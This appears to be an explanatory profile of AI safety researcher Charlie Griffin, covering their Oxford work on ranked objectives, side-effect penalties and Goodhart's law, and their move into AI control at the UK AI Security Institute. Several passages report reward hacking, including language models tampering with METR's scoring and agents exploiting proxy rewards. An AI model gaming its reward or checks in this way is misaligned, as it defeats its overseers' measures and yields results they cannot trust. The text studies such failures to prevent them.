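# Charlie Griffin: from an Oxford doctorate to the UK AI Security Institute

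## Career from Oxford to the UK AI Security Institute

Charlie Griffin is an AI safety researcher who began in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Oxford. They helped to run LASR Labs, a London programme in which small supervised teams write a research paper, and later joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Griffin is best known for joint theoretical work on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Much of that work examines what happens when the reward is a flawed measure of what the designers want. Their later research is on how to oversee AI systems.

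### Doctoral research at Oxford

Griffin's first papers date from 2022. Griffin and three others in Oxford's computer science department wrote *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which developed algorithms for objectives in a strict order of priority. A second paper that year dealt with penalties for side effects, the changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Both came out before Griffin's funded doctorate began. The studentship runs from 30 September 2023 to 30 March 2027, according to *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the award record published by UKRI, the national research funder. It is unclear what position Griffin held in the department before then.

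The doctorate (a DPhil at Oxford) has two supervisors, Alessandro Abate and Marta Kwiatkowska. Abate leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV), which combines control theory and machine learning with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. Abate's interest in AI safety grew out of this background. On the Future of Life Institute's *Alessandro Abate* page, Abate notes that engineers already do this kind of safety assurance for aircraft, spacecraft and critical infrastructure, and argues that AI now needs it too, especially where machines interact with people. Kwiatkowska works on probabilistic verification, which uses software to calculate how likely a system with random behaviour is to fail, and leads the development of PRISM, a widely used tool for these calculations.

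In June 2026, the University of Oxford's *Charlie Griffin* page still listed Griffin as a "Doctoral Student" at Green Templeton College. The studentship also runs into 2027, so there is no good reason to think Griffin has finished the DPhil.

At Oxford, Griffin worked with Joar Skalse on ranked objectives and again on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023). Skalse's own Oxford doctorate was mostly about the theory of learning reward functions from human data. Lewis Hammond, who studies game theory and cooperation among AI agents, co-wrote a paper with Griffin in 2022.

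### Reinforcement learning, true rewards and proxy rewards

These papers all build on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution μ over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a cleaning robot, the state might record its location and which rooms are dirty, and the actions might be to move or to vacuum. At each step the robot takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and enters a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

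A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The expected return J(π) is the average of G over the trajectories the policy can produce, and an optimal policy has the highest J. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 8 that arrives in three steps adds 0.9³ × 8, or about 5.8, to the return, more than an immediate reward of 5 would add. With γ = 0.5, the same delayed reward adds 1.

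Usually the agent starts out without knowing the transition function and has to learn from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method on which the ranked-objectives paper builds, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then updates the estimate:

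new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q available in s′)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates approach the correct values. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest Q.

This procedure doesn't check whether the reward function was the right one. The cleaning robot's owner wants clean rooms, so the true reward would be for clean rooms. A designer who finds that hard to measure might instead use a proxy reward, given for every gram of dirt the robot sucks up. The two rewards usually rise together, but a robot that tips the dirt out and collects it again can earn more than one that just cleans. Formally, the true reward R₀ and the proxy reward R₁ are functions on the same states and actions. Training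 raises the expected return under R₁, while the owner cares about the expected return under R₀.

Karwowski and colleagues treat this as normal, since hardly any complex real-world task has a reward function that captures it perfectly. Learning the reward from human feedback is an increasingly popular alternative. A learned reward model may be accurate for the kinds of behaviour that people judged, but training an agent against it pushes the agent towards other kinds, where the model's scores may be wrong.

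### Griffin's doctoral plan

Griffin's first-person abstract for the doctorate, in the UKRI record, is about this gap between the reward and the intention. Griffin wrote that most earlier research had focused on getting agents to score highly, and that in small or toy environments the difficulty of learning had hidden the difficulty of choosing the reward. Griffin proposed to assume that agents are very good at earning whatever reward is on offer, and to ask, "how do we reward them for the right behaviours?" Griffin gave the example of ChatGPT, whose reward model learns from human labels and matches the designers' intentions only approximately, so the chatbot may learn to exploit the errors.

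The plan starts with the theory of how agents fail when the reward is wrong. Griffin suggested studying ways to optimise an imperfect reward "softly", meaning less aggressively because the reward is not fully trusted. As an alternative, they suggested deriving bounds on how badly an agent can perform given a known error in the reward model.

A textbook argument illustrates such a bound. If the true and proxy rewards never differ by more than ε at any step, then any policy's expected returns under the two rewards differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The proxy can overrate the policy it ranks best by this amount and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount, so choosing the proxy's best policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, so a small error at each step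 could reduce the true return by up to a fifth of the maximum. The argument also requires the ε limit to hold everywhere, including for behaviour that no human labelled, and nobody can usually guarantee that for a learned reward model.

Griffin also wanted to find safer or more accurate ways to specify rewards, and to learn whether some kinds of error lead to more benign behaviour than others. Finally, he wanted to study training methods that sidestep the reward function. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats its goal as uncertain and asks questions when in doubt. Another is goal-conditioning, in which the agent receives a goal as part of its input and learns to reach it.

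According to the abstract, the project builds on earlier OXCAV work on side effects, reward gaming and Goodhart's law, so the doctorate continues research that Griffin had already joined. However, the abstract describes a plan and gives little indication of what a finished thesis would contain.

### From reward theory to the oversight of AI systems

Griffin's move into AI safety is hard to date because his research involved safety from the start. His early work with Skalse and colleagues already offered ranked objectives as a way to impose safety constraints on an agent. After 2023, the setting of his work changed, and then its subject.

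The dates come from Griffin's list of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. The earliest post, on the Goodhart paper, is from 16 October 2023, about two weeks into the studentship. On 8 November 2023 Griffin posted about five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs, the forerunner of LASR Labs. The list also includes materials from a workshop on scenario forecasting in March 2024, a call for applications to LASR Labs in April, a post titled *Games for AI Control* on 11 July, and another LASR Labs call in October.

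Griffin's work since then, including a safety-case sketch from March 2026, is mostly about how to oversee AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The doctoral plan addressed a different problem, how to design rewards so that a system behaves well, whereas oversight has to work even if the rewards fail to achieve that.

### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test leading AI systems before companies release them, brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and do their own research. AISI says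 its grant funding is more than £15 million.

AISI's powers are limited. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, points out that ministers set it up without legislation. If a company refuses to give the institute access to a model before release, no one is required to report the refusal to Parliament or the public. Testing before release therefore depends heavily on the companies' goodwill.

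There is little public evidence about Griffin's post at the institute. Exceeds AI, a website with automated profiles of programmers, credits Griffin with contributions to control-arena, a software repository in the British government's GitHub account. This links Griffin to the institute's software but does not establish their job title. It is also unclear when they started, which team they joined, and whether they paused their doctorate or continued it alongside the job.

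AISI has researched safety cases, the form that Griffin's March 2026 sketch takes, since 2024. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long asked for them. The writer starts with an overall claim, such as that a company can let an AI model write code for its internal systems without serious harm. They then break it into narrower claims and support each with test results or other evidence, so a critic can point to the step that fails. A sketch sets out the claims and the kind of evidence each would need, before all of that evidence is available.

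How hard it is to make a safety case depends on how capable the model is. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving described research on safety cases for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. He had in mind models ranging from those too weak to cause severe harm to those strong enough for misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, to be a concern. For the weakest models, tests showing that they lack dangerous abilities may be enough. For stronger models, that argument is no longer available, and the case has to rest on safeguards around the model or on evidence about how it tends to behave.

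AISI started a Safety Case Team soon after Irving arrived in April 2024 and later split it into several teams. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* attributes the split to differences in how settled each risk is. AI developers broadly agree on the danger of someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards against it that AISI's staff can try to break. People disagree much more about how plausible loss of control is and what form it would take. When AISI began researching AI control, or ways to keep a system from doing harm even if it tries to, no developer had such measures in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

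### Public comments

In a comment on LessWrong, Griffin agreed with another user that misalignment is mostly a sensible idea for optimisers or agents, systems usefully described as pursuing a goal. Griffin wrote that large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, are "probably not perfectly modelled as agents", and that applying the idea to them gets messy. Griffin thought other words that imply intention, such as "deception", have the same problem.

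They did not want to stop using the word. Griffin gave the contrast between "the METR reward hackers" and "the Coast Runners case" as an example of where even a messy definition helps. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reported language models that cheated on its tests by tampering with the scoring. Griffin did not spell out the difference, but presumably the boat agent had only its score to go on, while the language models could tell that their users wanted something else.

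In their doctoral plan, Griffin had assumed very competent agents and asked what to reward them for. That assumption suits theorems about MDPs, and Griffin did not withdraw it, but their comment suggests that they see limits to applying it to language models. They agreed that it makes more sense to test a system by looking at the results of what it does. This is why they think it is "a lot easier" to evaluate a control monitor, a safeguard that watches an AI system's actions, by whether it prevents bad outcomes. An evaluator can check whether a harmful change got into a piece of software without first settling whether the model that wrote it meant any harm.

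## Ranked objectives and penalties for side effects: two papers of 2022

Griffin's two papers of 2022, both co-written, propose different remedies for an incomplete reward function. The ranked-objectives paper, from the AI conference IJCAI, splits the aims into several reward functions and ranks them by priority. The side-effects paper, from a safety workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, adds a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings.

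### Objectives in strict order

Skalse and colleagues use Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of a ranked task. A robot must obey orders unless doing so would harm a person. A weighted sum of the two objectives would not guarantee this. Even if harm counted a thousand times as much as disobedience, the robot would still harm someone if enough orders depended on it.

The formal definition uses m reward functions, ranked by importance rather than weighted, where Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π under the i-th. The first step keeps only the policies with the highest J₁. The second keeps only those among them with the highest J₂, and so on down to Jₘ. Any policy that remains is lexicographically optimal. The term comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its place only among words with the same first letter.

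Constrained reinforcement learning, the more usual approach to safety, maximises performance while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The designer has to choose that limit, and may not know what level of safety is achievable. With ranked objectives, the designer can instead ask for the best-performing policy among the safest possible ones. The drawback is that even the smallest real gain in safety outweighs any loss of performance.

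### Filtering actions one objective at a time

The value-based algorithm keeps a separate set of Q-values for each objective. If safety comes first and performance second, Q₁ scores each action on safety and Q₂ scores it on performance. Training repeats these steps:

1. Find the highest Q₁ in the current state and discard every action more than a tolerance τ below it.
2. Among the remaining actions, find the highest Q₂ and discard every action more than τ below that. Continue through the other objectives, then choose at random from whatever is left.
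3. Occasionally ignore the filters and take a random action, so that the agent keeps exploring.
4. Observe the next state and the reward for each objective, and update all the Q-values.

Suppose that τ = 0.1 and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Safety (Q₁) | Performance (Q₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 9.95 | 5 | 14.95 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The safety filter keeps A and B, which both score at least 9.9. The agent then chooses B, which performs better. An agent that added the scores instead would choose C and give up three points of safety.

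B is the right choice if the 0.05 gap in safety is only noise. Q-values are estimated from random experience, so two equally safe actions will rarely have identical scores. With no tolerance, the algorithm would usually choose between them based on noise, and performance would hardly ever affect the choice. But if A really is 0.05 safer, strict priority requires A, and the tolerance has made the algorithm choose the wrong action.

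The update in step 4 also differs from ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Skalse and colleagues take the maximum only over actions that survive the filters for all higher objectives. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a state that has two actions. One is worth 2 on the first objective and 3 on the second, and the other is worth 1 and 4. The agent should take the first action, so the state is worth 3 on the second objective, even though the other action would give 4.

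### The convergence theorem and the tolerance

Skalse and colleagues proved that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Either the discount factors must be below 1 or every policy must be certain to reach an end state. The usual Q-learning conditions on learning rates and exploration must also hold. τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Presumably this means the smallest nonzero gap, because if no two actions ever tied, only the top objective would matter.

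The proof takes the objectives in order. The agent learns Q₁ much as it would if there were no other objectives, so its estimates of Q₁ converge. Once they are accurate enough, the set of actions that pass the first filter stops changing. From then on, the agent learns Q₂ as if only those actions existed, and the same argument applies to each later objective.

The condition on τ is the hardest to meet because it depends on the true values, which the agent has yet to learn. According to the paper, the upper limit generally cannot be known in advance. As a fallback, the paper proves that for any positive τ, the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 10 when τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

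No such guarantee covers the third objective. Xue and colleagues give an example with three actions worth (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1) on three objectives. The first action is the right choice. A loose filter on the first objective discards the second action but keeps the third, since 4 is close to 5. The filter on the second objective discards the first action, because 5 is far below 10. This leaves the agent with the third action, which scores only 1 on the third objective.

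An obvious remedy is to shrink τ to zero during training. But if τ shrinks faster than the Q-values settle, the filter may permanently discard an action that is tied for best. Skalse and colleagues expected a very slow schedule to work in practice but did not prove it.

The theorem also covers only the policy that the agent eventually reaches. To reach it, the agent has to try every action in every state repeatedly, including the dangerous ones. The paper states that its algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is much less so for a robot that learns among people.

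### The policy-gradient version

A policy-gradient method skips the filtering of actions and adjusts the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in whatever direction raises the expected return. With two objectives, the method could first raise K₁(θ), its measure of success on objective 1, until it settles at some value k₁. It would then solve a constrained problem:

maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ

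A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a price for falling short:

L(θ, λ) = K₂(θ) + λ(K₁(θ) − k₁ + τ)

The algorithm changes θ to raise L and changes λ to lower it. If K₁ drops below k₁ − τ, the bracket is negative, so λ rises and the next updates to the policy give more weight to objective 1. When K₁ is above k₁ − τ, λ falls again, though never below zero.

Finishing each objective before starting the next could be slow, so the algorithm learns them all at once, with larger learning rates for higher-priority objectives. The ratio of the slower rates to the faster ones tends to zero, so the algorithm can treat objective 1 as settled when it adjusts the policy for objective 2. Each step still follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the multipliers keep changing the weights to preserve the ranking.

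Skalse and colleagues proved that this scheme inherits the convergence guarantees of the single-objective method inside it. They applied the scheme to two standard methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The A2C version converges to a policy close to a local optimum, so small changes to its parameters cannot improve it by much. Under strong assumptions, the PPO version gets close to a global optimum, with an error that vanishes only as the neural networks become infinitely wide.

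The proof of the global result has a weak step. It assumes that if learning cannot get stuck on any one objective, it cannot get stuck on a weighted sum of them. This is false for functions in general, but it holds if all the objectives share a discount factor, because the weighted sum is then the expected return of a single combined reward.

### Experiments with ranked objectives

To measure learning time, Skalse and colleagues generated 30 random tasks for each setting, with 256 or 512 states, four actions and varying numbers of objectives. They counted the episodes until each agent's average reward settled. The number of episodes grew less than proportionally with the number of objectives, which is encouraging for tasks with many objectives. But a stable average does not prove that the agent has found the right policy.

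They also compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, running each ten times in three simulated environments. RCPO keeps the expected cost below a limit, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost. Their own algorithms, the A2C and PPO versions and LDQN (the value-based algorithm with a neural network), had to minimise cost first and then maximise reward.

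In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe zone. The constrained methods had a cost limit of 10. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as standard agents that ignored the cost. LDQN still sometimes left the safe zone, although an agent can earn high rewards in CartSafe while staying inside it.

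GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where each step has a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. The cost limit was 5. Here LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. That may be the correct solution to the problem as posed, since any route past unsafe squares carries some risk. The A2C and PPO versions were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most reward.

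In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1 per collision. Every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent pursues the second objective if the first is too difficult. This is worrying when the first objective is safety, since a car that cannot avoid collisions should probably not set off.

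The paper concludes that its algorithms generally compare favourably with constrained methods. The results support this only loosely, since LDQN did best in CartSafe but earned no reward in GridNav. The methods were also solving slightly different problems, because constrained methods aren't rewarded for reducing a cost already below its limit.

### Later work on ranked objectives

The 2022 theorems establish where learning ends up but not how much the agent loses on the way. Xue and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2025 with the first regret bounds for ranked objectives in this setting. Regret is the total shortfall, over all training episodes, compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for objective i is:

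(1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) × dH²√K

Here K is the number of episodes, H is the length of each, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. The symbol λ, previously a multiplier, now limits how much a lower objective can gain for each unit lost on the higher ones. In the example with (5, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1), the second objective gains 5 for a loss of 1 on the first, so λ must be at least 5. With λ = 5, the bound for the third objective is 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 times the bound for the first.

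Because the bound grows with √K, the average loss per episode shrinks as training goes on. When safety is the top objective, the bound also limits the total safety lost during training, which the 2022 theorems do not. The algorithm achieves this bound by widening its filters in proportion to λ, so that they keep the best action, and tightening them as its estimates improve.

The guarantee can be very loose. A task with 256 states and four actions, and no simpler description, needs d = 1,024. If episodes last ten steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 per episode, but the bound falls below 10 only after about 100 million episodes. The algorithm also takes λ as an input, so a user who did not know how to set τ must now know λ instead. Xue and colleagues leave open whether comparable bounds are possible without this assumption.

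The 2022 paper belongs to a growing line of research that also includes Tercan and Prabhu's *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Choosing thresholds has remained difficult. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues criticise existing methods that rely on rules of thumb to tune them, and propose a policy-gradient method based on projections instead. In *Beyond the Lower Bound*, Xue, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler case where each decision stands alone. One of their algorithms learns from the rewards for all objectives at once, and its regret falls below the known lower bound for a single objective. Extra objectives can therefore make learning easier, because they carry information about one another.

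### A penalty for the final impact

A ranking covers only the objectives that someone thought to include. A designer who wants a robot to fetch a box may not think to mention the vase in its way. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) defines side effects of this kind as ones that would remain even if the agent had the best possible policy for its reward function, so more training does not help with them.

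A common remedy for side effects is to subtract a penalty at each step for the distance between the current state and a baseline, such as the starting state. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proposed "distance-impact penalties", which also use a measure of distance between states, and proved that their size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

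A simple way to get this property is to penalize the agent at each step by the change in its distance from the starting state. If the distances over an episode are 0, 1, 3 and 1, the changes are +1, +2 and −2, which sum to 1, the final distance. The intermediate distances cancel, however long the episode is. A penalty on the distance itself at every step would total 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Under the first scheme, a robot can move a chair out of its way and put it back with no net penalty, but it is still penalized for breaking a vase. The scheme also gives no net penalty for temporary harm, such as cutting off someone's power for an hour, if the final state looks the same.

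With discounting, the terms cancel only if the penalty for moving from state s to s′ is γd(s′) − d(s), where d is the distance from the start. With γ = 0.9, the three penalties are 0.9, 1.7 and −2.1. Their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.7 − 0.81 × 2.1 = 0.729, which is the final distance of 1 multiplied by 0.9³.

This formula has the same form as potential-based reward shaping, a standard way to give an agent hints about how to solve a task. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that such shaping is popular because it provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The usual guarantee requires the formula's last term to vanish, either because the final state always has a potential of zero or because discounting over an endless task shrinks the term to zero. A penalty on the final impact has to keep that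 term, because its purpose is to change the policy.

### The choice of distance measure

Griffin and colleagues also asked what happens if the designer chooses the wrong penalty. They extended known results on reward shaping, proved necessary and sufficient conditions for the optimal policy to stay the same despite the error, and bounded how far wrong an optimal policy can go.

With the simple undiscounted penalty, penalizing only final impact limits the effect of errors in the distance measure. Two distance measures that disagree only about states in which no episode ends produce the same totals, and therefore the same optimal policy. If two measures differ by at most δ on final states, the policy that is best under one loses at most 2δ under the other, or 0.2 when δ = 0.1. If the agent were instead penalized for its distance at every step, the errors would add up over time, as they do with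 an inaccurate reward function, and the loss could reach 20 with the same δ and γ = 0.99.

In tests on a range of grid worlds, the penalties prevented side effects while letting the agent complete its task. Griffin and colleagues also describe them as scalable and compatible with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model of the environment. This compatibility gives them a practical advantage over penalties that compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which usually requires a simulation. The Future of Life Institute (2018) also notes that a "do nothing" action is not always available or meaningful.

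The main weakness is that someone still has to choose the distance measure. Counting the objects that have moved may be enough in a grid world, but in a real house, a measure based on physical change might treat a rearranged bookshelf as worse than a deleted file. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that side effects can be negative, neutral or positive, and distance alone does not distinguish them. In *Worrying about the Vase*, a post on a different approach to side effects, Alex Turner similarly objects that a symmetric measure penalises breaking a vase and saving one equally.

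The choice of baseline also causes problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports tests in which agents had to reach a goal near a conveyor belt carrying sushi. Under two of the penalties that used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the scene from changing. Using inaction as the baseline solved this, but in a test where the agent's task was to rescue a vase from a belt, some penalties led it to take the vase off and then put it back on, restoring the outcome that would have occurred if it had done nothing. A penalty on final impact alone would not rule out either behaviour, since both bring the final state closer to the baseline.

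Ranking the objectives could remove the need to choose how heavily to weight the penalty against the task. If low impact came first, the agent would often do best by doing nothing. If the task came first, the agent would choose the least disruptive of the best policies, but it would accept any amount of damage for a slightly better result on the task.

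## Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

The two papers of 2022 tried to give agents better objectives. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues instead accepted that the proxy reward is flawed and worked out how far an agent can safely optimise it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results, for example, are a fairly good measure of what students know until the stakes are high enough for students to cheat. In reinforcement learning, "Goodharting" means that the true return first rises and then falls as the agent trains on the proxy.

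Jacek Karwowski, Oliver Hayman, Xingjian Bai, Klaus Kiendlhofer, Griffin and Skalse released the paper as a preprint in October 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. It came out of a student research programme in Oxford, where Skalse mentored the project. The ICLR version has no statement of who did what, so Griffin's part is unknown.

### Policies as points in a polytope

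The paper's explanation is geometric. It replaces each policy π with an occupancy measure η, a list with one number for every pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t

If a robot is certain to vacuum the kitchen at steps 0 and 2 only, and γ = 0.9, the entry for vacuuming in the kitchen is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that pair and adding the results gives the expected return, J(π) = η · R. The return is a linear function of η, though it can depend on the policy's probabilities in a complicated way.

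The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, written Ω. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Its faces arise because no entry in an occupancy measure can be negative. On each face, the agent never takes a certain action in a certain state.

A cleaning robot that makes only one decision has a polytope small enough to draw. Suppose it has three options:

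| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 8 | 9 |
| Tip out dirt and collect it again | 10 | 6 |

With a single decision, η is the three probabilities. They add up to 1, so Ω is a triangle with one corner per action.

Only the part of a reward that points along Ω affects how policies rank. Adding 5 to every reward in the table, for instance, would not change the ranking. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project each reward onto the directions in which η can move, which also removes potential-based shaping terms like those in the side-effects work. They measure the distance between two rewards as the angle between their projections, which is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. For the robot, projecting means subtracting each column's average, which leaves (−6, 2, 4) for the proxy and (−5, 4, 1) for the true reward, with an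 angle of 30° between them.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

Suppose the robot starts at the centre of the triangle, choosing at random, with a true return of 5. Training moves η in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, so the robot idles less and both cleans and tips out dirt more often. When it no longer idles at all, it cleans four times in nine and tips out dirt five times in nine, and its true return has risen to 7.33.

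The path has now hit an edge and has to turn. The robot can only raise the proxy return further by replacing cleaning with tipping. Once it always tips, the proxy return has risen from 9.11 to its maximum of 10, but the true return has dropped to 6.

The same thing can happen in larger polytopes, where the path may hit many faces. On the first straight stretch, the true return always rises if the two rewards are less than 90° apart. After a turn, the path is at an angle α to the proxy, and the true return falls if the path is more than 90° from the true reward. If the rewards are θ apart, this can happen only when α + θ exceeds 90°. With θ = 30°, an α of 61° may be enough, but with θ = 10°, α must exceed 80°, which is why Goodharting is rarer when the rewards are close together.

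Karwowski and colleagues also proved that α never shrinks along this path. Because Ω is convex, if a later stretch raised the proxy faster than an earlier one, the agent could have taken a more direct route and raised it faster from the start. The danger therefore grows as training continues.

The argument assumes steepest ascent, in which η always moves in the best available direction. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this path. A commenter on their forum post, who had used the same geometry in a doctoral thesis, thought that reinforcement learning on language models was probably extremely different. Their reply addressed a technical point in the comment but not this objection. The objection weakens the explanation for Goodharting in language models more than the evidence that it happens. As Karwowski and colleagues note, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had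 already found a similar rise and fall in language models trained against a learned reward model.

### A rule for early stopping

An agent that sees only the proxy cannot tell whether a turn is harmful. But a designer who knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the rewards can tell whether it might be. The rule is to stop before the first step for which:

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved in Ω < sin(θ) × length of the projected proxy reward

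If θ = 30° and the length is 1, the threshold is 0.5. On the first stretch, the gain per unit of distance is 1, so training continues. If a turn cuts the gain to 0.8, the path is 37° from the proxy and at most 67° from the true reward, so the true return must still be rising. If another turn cuts the gain to 0.4, the path is 66° from the proxy and could be up to 96° from the true reward. Because that is more than 90°, the true return could fall by up to 0.11 per unit of distance, and training stops.

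The threshold is exact. Below it, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall, and above it none would. But the rule is pessimistic, because the true reward may not be one that falls. In the last step of the example, a true reward 30° from the proxy on the other side would have gained 0.80 per unit.

This version of the rule follows Corollary 1 in the paper. The pseudocode in both the preprint and the ICLR version has the inequality reversed, which would make the agent stop while its gains were still high.

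For the cleaning robot, the projected proxy has a length of 7.48, so the threshold is 3.74. The gain is 7.48 per unit on the first stretch and 1.41 along the edge. The robot therefore stops at the turn, with a true return of 7.33 instead of 6, though always cleaning would have given 9. It still tips out dirt more than half the time. Another commenter saw this as a general problem, because policies that stop early may be quite random, so a good average return can hide bad individual runs.

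### Proxies that break down in new situations

John Wentworth objected in the forum thread that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. A proxy that is only slightly off everywhere does limited harm, as in the ε bound discussed earlier. In the classic failures, however, the proxy stops tracking the goal altogether once people change their behaviour. Wentworth's examples were a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and Soviet nail factories that met their targets by making huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

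*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a numerical example of this kind. A text generator produces two ordinary outputs with probability 49% each and a rare third output with probability 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the ordinary outputs correctly and correlates with acceptability overall, but full optimisation selects the rare third output, the least acceptable of the three. In a common theoretical model, training multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward. Under this model, average acceptability first rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 and then falls towards 0.4.

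A co-author of the paper replied to Wentworth that the disagreement was about how to measure distance. The angle between rewards weights all states and actions equally, whereas people tend to judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen. The snake bounty looked like a good proxy while people were hunting wild snakes, but a measure that also covered snake farms would have shown a large gap. The co-author accepted that the results are mainly useful when trainers can estimate this distance, and that many of the numbers involved are hard to estimate.

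In theory, a known θ answers Wentworth's objection, because the bound covers situations that no one has yet seen, but θ is hard to know. Suppose the robot's designer has only watched it idle and clean. The proxy ranks those two actions correctly, so the designer might assume that θ is at most 5°. But with any bound below about 11°, the rule lets the robot continue along the edge until it always tips out dirt. The paper acknowledges that a bound that is too low can allow as much Goodharting as ordinary training.

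A very cautious bound is safe but not very useful. With θ = 80°, any turn of more than 10° ends training. One commenter suspected that the method would stop too early to be useful, and gave the example of Super Mario with a proxy that rewards moving right. Moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit, so an agent that had to allow for the possibility that the true reward favours falling into pits would stop before learning to jump. Another reader replied that a bound on the angle can rule out rewards so opposed to the proxy, but that how to get such a bound was "a pretty big question".

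Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. They also outline a way to combine training with feedback, in which the designer collects more information whenever the rule would stop the agent, obtains a better proxy with a smaller θ, and resumes training. They prove that this process ends at the best policy under the true reward if θ keeps shrinking towards zero. This condition is strong because the feedback must eventually reveal the true reward as precisely as the agent needs.

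### Training for the worst case

Early stopping chooses a point on a single training path. The paper's second method searches all policies for the one with the highest worst-case true return, where the true reward can be any reward of the same projected length within θ of the proxy. For a projected proxy of length 1, this means maximising:

distance along the proxy's direction − tan(θ) × distance sideways

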